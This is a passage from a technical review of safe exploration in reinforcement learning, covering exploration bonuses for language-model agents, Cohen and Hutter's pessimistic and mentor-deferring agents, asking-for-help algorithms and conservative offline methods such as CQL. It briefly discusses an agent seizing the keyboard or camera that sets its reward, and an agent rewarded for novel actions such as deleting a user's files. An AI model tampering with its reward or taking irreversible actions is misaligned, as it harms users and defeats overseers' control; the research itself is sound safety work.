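The first two rows compare the same GRPO training with and without a bonus. In the last two, the figures without the bonus are the published results of the strongest competing method. That method differs in other ways too, so the penalty may not explain the whole gain. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), however, reports a smaller improvement from a bonus for retrieving unusual sets of documents than from the task reward alone, although a technical fault cut the bonus run short.

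These bonuses create a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the model produces its own noise, because it can always write improbable text. Zhang and colleagues exclude repetition, needless code and rare characters that the model writes only to earn the bonus. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward, so it cannot turn a penalty into a reward. In RARE-TRAP, a cap below one quarter would keep the total for a pull under 0.5, so the bonus could never make pulling look better than staying. *ExTra* (2026) goes further and rewards novelty only among correct answers.

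Decay mattered here too. Without it, Dai and colleagues' bonus brought no average gain, and the best schedule kept the bonus's weight high early in training and then removed it abruptly. As a useful side effect, the bonus kept the model less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, whereas ordinary GRPO training gradually made it equally confident in both.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a bonus can keep rewarding a model for repeating wrong answers to maths questions, even though the repetition gives it no new information. Their bonus was $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that final answer to that question. The models solved more training questions, but they did not consistently do better on new ones. When Song and colleagues subtracted a constant from the bonus, it became a penalty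 for frequent answers, and test results improved. With a constant of 0.5, the penalty starts once the model has given an answer more than four times.

None of these papers measures unsafe behaviour in its main experiments. The papers report accuracy, variety and wasted steps, and the tasks offer little opportunity for harm. A model that gets a maths question wrong loses some reward and moves on to another question. Dupty and colleagues count invalid actions, such as trying to use an object that the agent isn't holding, but they assume that a failed action leaves the environment unchanged. Their penalty could have a different effect where accidents end an episode, because an agent that has run out of new things to see would avoid further penalties by having an accident.

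### Exploring with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt during a task if its input includes a record of what it has seen. Dupty and colleagues' results show that it can also keep exploring in places outside its training. They trained two agents from the same model with identical settings, except that only one received the penalty for repeated observations, and then tested both in unfamiliar rooms.

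| In unfamiliar rooms | Trained without the penalty | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a repeated observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Tasks in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

This is direct evidence that an exploration reward can shape behaviour after training. The habit was useful here because the agent had to search for objects. But in a separate comparison, when the fully trained agent failed a task, it typically kept visiting new states until it ran out of steps.

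What counts as new affects how risky such a habit could be. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains an agent to explore applications through their graphical interface and rewards it whenever an action runs program code that no earlier action has run. The record of code already run persists when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent cannot earn the reward twice for the same discovery. By this measure, the first click on a button that permanently deletes a user's files would earn as much reward as the first click on a help page, though the deletion would do no harm in a test copy of an application.

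Language-model agents do not always explore much by default. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions in the agents' working environments, and the agents often found them but did not use them. Giving the agents more tools improved their performance but made them less likely to investigate what they had found. Instructing them to examine every discovered file before proceeding made them more likely to investigate. The pull towards unfamiliar things therefore depends heavily on training, tools and instructions, and we cannot assume that every capable agent has it.

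### A single life

Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018), in *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning*, describe an agent that nobody ever resets. It has a single stream of experience in a world too large to explore fully, and its choices can permanently rule out some futures. Such an agent cannot learn from its own death, and its training has no end at which a developer would naturally remove the exploration bonus.

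There may also be a good reason to keep the bonus. Schaul and colleagues suggest that an agent in a changing world may need encouragement to keep looking for better behaviour instead of settling. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring for a similar reason. But the longer an agent explores, the more often it risks a trap. Early choices matter too. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, a count-based bonus led the agent to skip its only chance of inspection.

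In a large world, a bonus may never fade overall, even if it fades in every familiar place, because the agent can keep finding new ones. In RARE-TRAP, a count-based bonus with $c = 1$ stops drawing the agent to the lever after 100 pulls. If the agent keeps finding new levers with the same odds and counts the pulls of each one separately, it has pulled 1,000 times after ten levers, and its chance of having survived is 37 per cent. After 46 levers, that chance is about 1 per cent.

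Schaul and colleagues doubt that optimism suits this setting, because it may encourage exhaustive exploration of a world that no agent can fully explore. They argue that the agent has to weigh novelty against its chance of survival, which may require estimating more than the average outcome. Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot illustrates why, because the route with the higher average reward almost surely destroys it eventually.

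These arguments come from a research agenda and have no experiments to support them. The language-model experiments do not test them either, because their episodes are short and the environments restart. A released agent with fixed weights is closer to having a single life when it works with someone's real files or accounts, because some actions there cannot be undone. If it learned to explore where failed actions changed nothing, its training may have done little to teach it which unfamiliar actions to avoid. Dupty and colleagues' results make it plausible that the habit of exploring would carry over, but they do not show whether it would lead to harm.

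Generalization could reduce the danger from a long series of levers. If a pseudo-count treats them all as the same kind of object, the agent pulls about 100 times in total instead of 100 times per lever, and its chance of ending in the trap stays near 10 per cent. The agent would also leave a later lever alone even if it were HEAVEN-LEVER.

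## Pessimistic universal agents and agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that nobody resets has to avoid some dangers it has never encountered. Its designers cannot list them all in advance, and a small bonus weight protects the agent only from losses it already predicts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that avoids an action until it has good reason to think the action is safe. The agent leaves exploration to a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it.

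### The worst of the most probable worlds

Like AIXI, the pessimistic agent gives every world-model on its list a prior probability and updates these probabilities with each observation. AIXI then maximizes expected reward averaged over all the models. The pessimistic agent instead takes four steps each time it acts.

1. It ranks the models by their current probability.
2. It takes models from the top until their probabilities add up to more than β, its *pessimism level*.
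3. For each policy, it finds the model in this set that gives the lowest expected reward.
4. It follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set from the second step, the agent's policy is

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose an agent at the lever assigns a probability of 0.9 to HEAVEN-LEVER, where a pull brings a reward of 1 forever, and 0.1 to SURE-TRAP. With β = 0.8, HEAVEN-LEVER alone covers more than the required share, so the set contains nothing else. Pulling is then worth 1 and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent pulls. With β = 0.95, the agent must add SURE-TRAP to the set. Pulling is now worth 0 in the worst case, while staying is worth 0.5 in both models, so the agent stays. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would pull, because the expected value of pulling is 0.9.

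Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an optimistic agent, which plans for the most favourable model in the set. Cohen and Hutter took their idea from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which uses a finite list of environments instead of a set of models that together hold a given share of its belief.

| Probability of HEAVEN-LEVER | β | Models in the set | Pessimist (minimum) | Optimist (maximum) |
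|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | HEAVEN-LEVER | Pulls | Pulls |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Both | Stays | Pulls |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | SURE-TRAP | Stays | Stays |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | Both | Stays | Pulls |

A higher β makes the pessimist more cautious and the optimist bolder, because both then consider more worlds.

Pessimism also protects an agent from dangers it has no particular reason to expect. In RARE-TRAP, an agent with a count-based bonus pulled 100 times because its estimates contained no sign of danger. A pessimistic agent stays even without such a sign, as long as its set of models contains one in which a pull leads to lasting low reward.

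### When the agent asks for help

Pessimism alone can leave an agent ignorant forever. The agent that stays at the lever learns nothing about it, so its reason for staying never goes away. At the start of its life, the agent has no experience of staying either, and with a high β its set of models may include one in which staying brings a reward of 0 forever. Every action then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

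The mentor solves both problems. The agent keeps a second list, of policies the mentor might be following, and updates its beliefs about them whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-policy at random according to its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and calculates the value that policy would achieve in that world-model. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

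Suppose the agent with β = 0.95 considers two mentors equally likely, one that always stays and one that pulls at once, and the margin is a random number between 0 and 2. The agent can ask only if it draws both HEAVEN-LEVER and the mentor that pulls, which has a probability of 0.45. The mentor's value of 1 then exceeds the agent's own value of 0.5 by 0.5, and the margin is smaller than that a quarter of the time. The agent therefore has about an 11 per cent chance of asking at each step.

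In this example, the agent needs to ask the mentor only once. If the mentor stays, the agent learns which mentor it has and stays from then on. If the mentor pulls and the lever leads to heaven, the agent earns 1 forever. The agent with β = 0.8 never asks, because it already values a pull at 1 and asking could not be worth more.

### At least as good as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to 0. They assume that the agent's list of possible environments includes the true one and that its list of possible mentor policies includes the mentor's true policy. Both lists may be countably infinite. The environment need not be ergodic and may depend on the entire history.

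They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive number, although the agent may still consider a reward of 0 possible. Under this assumption, a worst-case value of 0 makes the agent ask for help only finitely often. To fit the theory, the trap behind the lever would have to give a reward of something like 0.01 instead of 0.

Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee compares performance only from the agent's current position. It also allows the agent to miss large rewards. For example, if the lever leads to heaven but the mentor always stays, the agent may earn 0.5 forever. Because the guarantee allows this, it doesn't force the agent to explore. According to Cohen and Hutter, the only stronger performance result shown for general environments was asymptotic optimality, which rules out safe behaviour.

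A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½, so it averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever its β. They also argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain.

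### Respecting precedent

The main safety result is the *Probably Respecting Precedent* theorem. Let $E$ be some event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time:

$$P \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. The agent's list must contain every world-model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and a program must be able to check for $E$ within similar limits. But nobody has to write that program or even know how to describe the event. The proof has five steps.

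1. Imagine a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. A program can simulate the true environment and check for $E$, so the twin is on the agent's list.
2. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the true environment make the same predictions. Their probabilities therefore rise and fall together, and $c_E$ is the fixed ratio between them.
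3. While the twin's probability exceeds $1-\beta$, the twin must be in the agent's set, because all the models outside the set add up to less than $1-\beta$.
4. In the twin, any action that makes $E$ happen is worth 0. The agent therefore prefers any policy with a worst case above 0, and asks the mentor if there is none.
5. Misleading observations could reduce the probability of the true environment so far that the twin drops out of the set. But the chance that this probability ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, which yields the bound.

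The twin is a copy of the environment that turns bad, whereas the copy in the proof of the Try Everything lemma turns into heaven. A sufficiently pessimistic agent has to allow for the twin, just as an asymptotically optimal agent has to allow for the heavenly copy.

So, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check for such actions within the same limits. Cohen and Hutter also apply pessimism, more loosely, to an agent that might seize control of the keyboard or camera that determines its reward. Such an agent may be unsure whether its reward is whatever number someone enters or reflects how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from tampering once to find out. A pessimist whose set contains both possibilities would expect little reward from tampering if the second were true,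 so it would have no reason to experiment. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the question.

### How much pessimism is enough

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ in the bound is the prior probability of the twin. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 0.01 and the twin is a tenth as probable, at 0.001. With β = 0.95, the bound is $1 - 0.05/0.001 = -49$, which guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999.

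Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor control the agent for a while first. If the probability of the true environment rises from 0.01 to 0.9 in that time, the twin's rises to 0.09, and β = 0.9991 is enough. This improvement is limited because the ratio of the two probabilities doesn't change until $E$ happens. An accident that takes a long program to describe will tend to have a very improbable twin, however well the agent has learned its environment.

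For any given event, some β below 1 is high enough, but designers need the twin's probability to calculate it, and they can't calculate that probability for an accident they don't know how to describe. No single β covers every event, because the probabilities of all models add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 models can each have a probability above 0.001. With β = 0.999, the theorem therefore gives a useful bound for fewer than 1,000 different twins. This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, since one broad event can include many kinds of accident.

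The agent couldn't function if it avoided every event that had never happened before. "The agent acts for the 1,001st time" is one such event, and every available action would cause it, so the agent would have to ask the mentor at every step.

Computation is also an obstacle, because the agent has to update its beliefs over an enormous list of models and then plan for the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter consider this tractable only for very simple lists, and they hope that approximations will preserve the results. Deep learners use cruder forms of pessimism, such as lowering the estimated value of actions missing from their data.

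### Known risks and the mentor's own mistakes

The pessimistic agent assumes the worst about which world it is in, but not about its luck within that world. Suppose a pull in RARE-TRAP paid 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the agent knew this and knew the odds. Pulling forever would be worth

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{1-0.9\times 0.999}\approx 0.595,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for staying. Even a 99.9 per cent pessimistic agent would pull until it fell into the trap, after 1,000 pulls on average. The precedent theorem doesn't prevent this. An event in Cohen and Hutter's sense depends on the history and the agent's latest action, before the environment responds, so it can cover the act of pulling but not the bad luck that follows.

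Other designs do guard against bad luck. Heger's 1994 learning rule maximizes the return in the worst *outcome*, so it would never pull a lever with any chance of a trap. But Gaskett found, in experiments that Cohen and Hutter cite, that such extreme caution did more harm than good.

The mentor's actions carry risk too. Suppose the agent knows that a pull gives a reward of 0.6 but not how often it leads into the trap, and its list contains many finely spaced probabilities that it initially considers equally likely. With β = 0.95, the agent starts pulling for itself once the mentor has pulled 133 times without harm. With β = 0.99, it waits for 204 pulls. The mentor pulls the same lever in the same world, so 133 pulls carry a 12 per cent chance of sending the agent into the trap. Leaving exploration to a mentor is safer only if the mentor explores more safely than the agent would.

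The precedent theorem explicitly excludes whatever the mentor does. Once the mentor has caused an accident, the theorem no longer applies to the agent causing it again. A more specific event, such as a second accident of that kind, may still have a sufficiently probable twin.

Cohen and Hutter's agent relies only on the mentor's own behaviour, rather than on the mentor watching it and vetoing dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out.

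### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues had already proposed a simpler agent in the paper that contains the destruction theorem. Their agent, *Mentee*, also explores only by deferring to a mentor, but it has no pessimism level. When it doesn't defer, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, as AIXI does. Its probability of deferring is a sum of many small contributions, one for every length $m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and every delay $k$ from 0 to $m-1$. Each contribution is

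$$\frac{\min\{m,\;\eta\,G(m,k)\}}{m^3(m+1)},$$

where $G(m,k)$ is the information that, $k$ steps ago, Mentee expected to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily it asks, and the contributions can never add up to more than 1.

The rule resembles Inq's, with two changes. Mentee counts information about the mentor's policy as well as the environment, and it calculates what it would learn by following the mentor rather than the most informative plan. A fatal experiment that the mentor would never perform therefore gives Mentee no extra reason to explore.

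Mentee's probability of deferring goes to 0, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof requires that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's policy, that its prior has finite entropy, and that its effective horizon stays bounded. As with BayesExp, finite entropy limits how much Mentee can learn in total, so its probability of deferring cannot keep exceeding any fixed positive value.

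However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may generalize badly and destroy itself while exploiting. If Mentee is 90 per cent sure of HEAVEN-LEVER, it values a pull at 0.9 and pulls the lever the first time it doesn't defer, even after watching the mentor refuse to touch it. Mentee's beliefs about the environment and about the mentor are independent, so it learns from the refusal what the mentor does but not that the lever may be dangerous. A person watching an expert refuse would probably infer that it may be.

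### The grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. A single step in a trap therefore cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

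The agents' prior included traps, with equal probability assigned to a cell being empty, containing a wall, containing a dispenser or containing a trap. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, to which it deferred on only about 6.7 per cent of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Cohen and colleagues got similar results with several other random seeds. Mentee lost some reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and Mentee's approximate planning made it slow to return.

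The experiment illustrates the theory well but doesn't isolate the reason for Mentee's success. Of the four agents, only Mentee had a mentor, and that mentor knew where every trap was. The comparison also lacks an agent that maximizes expected reward without a mentor. Such an agent might have avoided many traps too, because its beliefs already included them, although it might have found fewer dispensers. The mentor was also perfectly safe, so the test doesn't show how Mentee would perform with a mentor who makes mistakes.

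### Guarantees that count early mistakes

The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent cover performance only in the limit, and only from whatever state the agent has reached. *Regret* is a stricter standard. Here it means the total reward an agent loses compared with another policy that starts from the same state, so reward lost to a trap counts for as long as the comparison lasts. A mentor can make low regret possible despite the "Heaven or Hell" problem by showing the agent which action is safe.

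Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this idea in Markov decision processes with finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, so it would never pull the lever unless the mentor had done so first. According to Plaut and colleagues' *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent's average regret then goes to 0 as its discount factor approaches 1, so it can become nearly optimal even with a mentor that often chooses poorly. Plaut and colleagues add that the method assumes a finite number of hypotheses and that its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

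A finite number of states is a strong assumption, because an agent with enough time could ask about every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption and consider only safety. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities.

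The 2024 paper requires the total additional risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to 0, because an agent can still be almost certain to die when only its *average* risk per step goes to 0. If an agent that lives for $T$ steps faces a risk of $1/\sqrt T$ at each of them, the risk per step goes to 0 as $T$ grows. But with 10,000 steps, the risk is still 1 per cent at each step, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving to the end.

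The paper shows that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor at a rate that doesn't go to 0 or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. It also shows that both the additional risk and the rate of asking can go to 0 if the mentor's policy is learnable, which roughly means that the agent could learn to predict the mentor's choices with few errors if errors did no harm.

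In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend this result from safety to reward. Their algorithm occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random, and uses the answers to train a predictor of the mentor's choices. In a new situation, the predictor outputs an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has already chosen it in a situation less than some distance $\varepsilon$ from the new one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

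The safety argument assumes *local generalization*. Under this assumption, applying advice from one situation in another changes the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. A wrong suggestion therefore adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes errors less dangerous, but it also makes more situations count as unfamiliar, so the agent has to ask more often.

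Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ so that the additional risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both shrink roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. They prove that an algorithm with such a guarantee earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The rate depends heavily on $n$. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

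| Dimensions | Share of steps on which the agent asks, for $T$ = one million | How much longer $T$ must be to halve this share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

The agent learns only from the mentor's choices and never sees its rewards, so the safety guarantee holds for every danger that satisfies local generalization, even if nobody has specified it. But the agent cannot discover that the mentor is wrong. If the mentor always stays at HEAVEN-LEVER, the agent learns to stay there too and has no regret, because its regret is measured against the mentor's policy rather than the best policy.

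The mentor-based methods have different requirements. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a prior that includes the true environment. Plaut and colleagues criticize Bayesian approaches for needing such a prior and for relying on beliefs that are hard to compute. Their own algorithms instead need a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat the two spots as nearly the same, and the agent could follow the wrong advice without asking the mentor.

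## Conservative and constrained methods in deep reinforcement learning

Most deep learners have no mentor to ask, but many can learn from a record of what people or other machines have done. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset of past actions and their outcomes, and takes no actions of its own until training ends. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error could hurt people. An offline agent does not need an exploration bonus, but it can still prefer actions missing from the dataset if it overestimates how good they are.

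### How errors make untried actions attractive

The agent's network estimates a value for every action, including those missing from the dataset. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose staying at the lever is correctly valued at 5 (before normalization) and 20 untried levers are all traps worth 0. If the network's estimates for the levers are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3, each lever has about a 5 per cent chance of looking better than staying, and there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one does.

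The error then spreads to familiar actions. If the network's estimate for one lever is 8, the training target for staying becomes $0.5 + 0.9\times 8 = 7.7$, because the target includes the discounted value of pulling that lever next.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent learning online can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) adds that some overestimation is useful online, because it makes the agent explore. An ordinary learner is therefore, in a sense, accidentally optimistic even without a bonus, but in SURE-TRAP the correction would come too late.

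### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), lowers the estimates of actions that the agent favours more than the data support. The network trains to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term is the usual one, which pulls each estimate towards its target $y$, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. $D$ is the dataset, and $\mu$ is a policy that favours actions with high current estimates. The first term pushes down the values of the actions that $\mu$ picks, and the second pushes up the values of the actions in the dataset. If a table holds the estimates, the two pressures balance at

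$$Q(s,a) = y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ is the share of the records for state $s$ in which someone took action $a$. If $\mu$ pulls the lever half the time but only 5 per cent of the records are pulls, the estimate for pulling falls by $9\alpha$ and the one for staying rises by about $0.5\alpha$.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated average value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value, though the estimate for a common action may still be too high. For simplicity, their proof assumes that every action appears in the data for every state, so it does not cover a lever that nobody has pulled. The penalty still lowers that lever's estimate, and no recorded outcome counteracts this.

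They also analyse a simpler objective that omits the second term and underestimates the value of even those actions that appear in the dataset. If the dataset contains only staying and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the simpler version values staying at 3, while the full version gives the correct value of 5.

The full CQL method did especially well on small or mixed datasets. With 1 per cent of the recorded play from another agent's training, it scored about 14,000 points on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, while the better of two rival methods scored 384. With 10 per cent of the data, CQL fell slightly behind a rival on two of five games.

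These scores show that conservative estimates lead to better policies, but they don't measure accidents. The penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. If a pull in RARE-TRAP gave a reward of 0.6 and the dataset came from one robot that had pulled 500 times without harm, a policy trained with CQL would pull. Pooling records from many robots could correct this, since an offline agent can learn from accidents that happened to others, but only if the pool includes records from the robots that ended up in the trap.

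### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Another approach is to learn a world-model from the dataset and train the policy on simulated experience. The danger is that the policy will seek out places where the model is wrong in its favour. Yu and colleagues' MOPO (2020) therefore trains the policy on a reduced reward,

$$\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty computed from several networks, and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty counts.

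Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.6 for an untried lever, with an uncertainty of 0.3. At $\lambda=1$, pulling the lever is worth 0.3 for that step, less than the 0.5 for staying. But if all the networks have learned the same mistake and the estimated uncertainty is only 0.05, pulling is worth 0.55 and the agent pulls the lever. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier offline methods based on uncertainty had generally performed poorly because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates.

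### Exploration with the sign reversed

Rezaeifar and colleagues make the relation to exploration bonuses explicit. Their *anti-exploration* agent learns from $r-b$, where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a bonus, high for unfamiliar actions, that an exploring agent would add to $r$.

Simply changing the sign would achieve little, however. Offline training only uses rewards for actions in the dataset, and those actions are familiar, so $b$ is close to 0 for all of them. The mistake enters through the estimated value of the *next* action, which may be missing from the data. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus there:

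$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')-b(s',a')\big].$$

If the network values the untried lever at 8 and its bonus is 10, subtracting the bonus gives the lever a value of $-2$. The agent then expects to stay, so the target for staying is correct: $0.5+0.9\times5=5$. The two ways of subtracting the bonus lead to the same policies if the agent can compute exact values for every action in every state, which an offline learner with a neural network cannot do.

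Random network distillation (RND), a popular novelty bonus, failed as a choice for $b$ in these experiments because it gave similar scores to recorded actions and random ones. The team instead trained a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions, and used its reconstruction error as the bonus. The table compares the resulting agent with CQL on data from mediocre policies for three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour.

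| Robot | Online method without a correction | Imitation of the data | CQL | Anti-exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| Walker | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Hopper | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 55.9 |

Anti-exploration averaged 50.3 over all 12 locomotion datasets, and CQL averaged 52.3. On 12 datasets for a robot hand, anti-exploration averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3. Rezaeifar and colleagues chose the weight of the bonus by how well the resulting agent performed on these tasks. A designer who can't risk testing unsafe policies would have to choose it another way.

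Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, traced RND's failure to how the networks combined the state with the action, which made it too hard for the policy to find actions with a low bonus. When they let one input rescale the features computed from the other, RND performed about as well as methods that train many networks. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, used a refined version of RND. Adding its bonus to the reward helped agents explore difficult environments, and subtracting the bonus kept offline agents close to their data.

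Changing the sign also reverses the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the dataset contains thousands of harmless pulls in RARE-TRAP and as many steps of staying, and that a fair coin flips whenever the agent stays. If $b$ is the expected squared prediction error, staying is worth $0.5-0.25=0.25$ per step and pulling about 0.399, so the agent avoids the harmless coin and pulls the lever. A penalty based only on epistemic uncertainty would not have this effect, because the agent has enough data about both actions.

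By 2026, the main complaint about conservative methods was that they are too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces one-step targets with targets that follow the recorded trajectory for several steps. The estimates then depend less on guesses about untried actions and stay closer to the value of the data-collecting policy. Kim and Oh report that this reduces excessive pessimism and consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL, the datasets that the earlier papers also used. They prove that their agent does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent eventually matches its mentor.

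### When learning continues online

Developers often train an agent offline and then let it keep learning from its own experience, so they have to decide what to do with the novelty penalty in the second stage. Suppose the network values an untried lever at 8 and staying is worth 5. A novelty penalty of 10 lowers the lever's value to -2, which is less than the value of staying.

If the penalty stays, the agent never pulls the lever, so it misses the reward in HEAVEN-LEVER. If the developers remove the penalty, the agent pulls on its first step without it, since nothing has corrected the estimate of 8. If they reduce the penalty evenly to 0 over 10,000 steps, the agent pulls after 7,000 steps, when the penalty drops below 3. Unless the agent learns something relevant about levers in the meantime, the schedule only determines when it takes the risk.

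CQL behaves differently because its penalty changes the value estimates themselves. Switching off the penalty does not raise the lever's low estimate, so the agent may keep avoiding the lever, at least until learning about other actions happens to shift that estimate.

Low estimates for *familiar* actions can have the opposite effect. Suppose the simpler objective has left the estimate for staying at 3 instead of 5, and the agent makes one harmless pull in RARE-TRAP. If the new target replaces the old estimate, the estimate for pulling becomes $0.4+0.9\times3=3.1$. The agent then prefers pulling, and because it no longer stays, it never learns that staying is worth more. It keeps pulling until it falls into the trap. Continuing to train on the old records would prevent this, because the next update would raise the estimate for staying to about 3.3.

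### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

A single penalty on everything unfamiliar discourages safe discoveries along with dangerous ones. Some methods therefore estimate safety separately from reward, so that the agent can be cautious about safety while remaining optimistic about reward.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that starts in a region it knows to be safe and extends this region step by step. Every state has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The agent accepts a new state $s$ as safe if some state $s'$ that it already accepts satisfies

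$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h,$$

where $l(s')$ is the lowest plausible safety value of $s'$, $d$ is the distance between the two states, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. For a rover that must avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees (a gradient of 0.47), suppose the ground at one spot slopes by at most 10 degrees (a gradient of 0.18). If the gradient cannot change by more than 0.1 per metre, everything within 2.9 metres is safe. The edge of a cliff would violate this assumption.

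The agent must also be able to return to the region it accepted earlier, since a safe state may be surrounded by unsafe ones. In effect, the agent explores only where its moves are reversible, which rules out any lever with no way back, whether it leads to a trap or to heaven. The theory also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so it doesn't cover the random trap in RARE-TRAP.

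Within the accepted region, the agent is optimistic about reward, adding a margin for uncertainty to its estimates as UCB does. It stops extending the region once it would stay inside even if rewards were as high as the evidence allows in the possibly safe area outside, and as low as the evidence allows inside.

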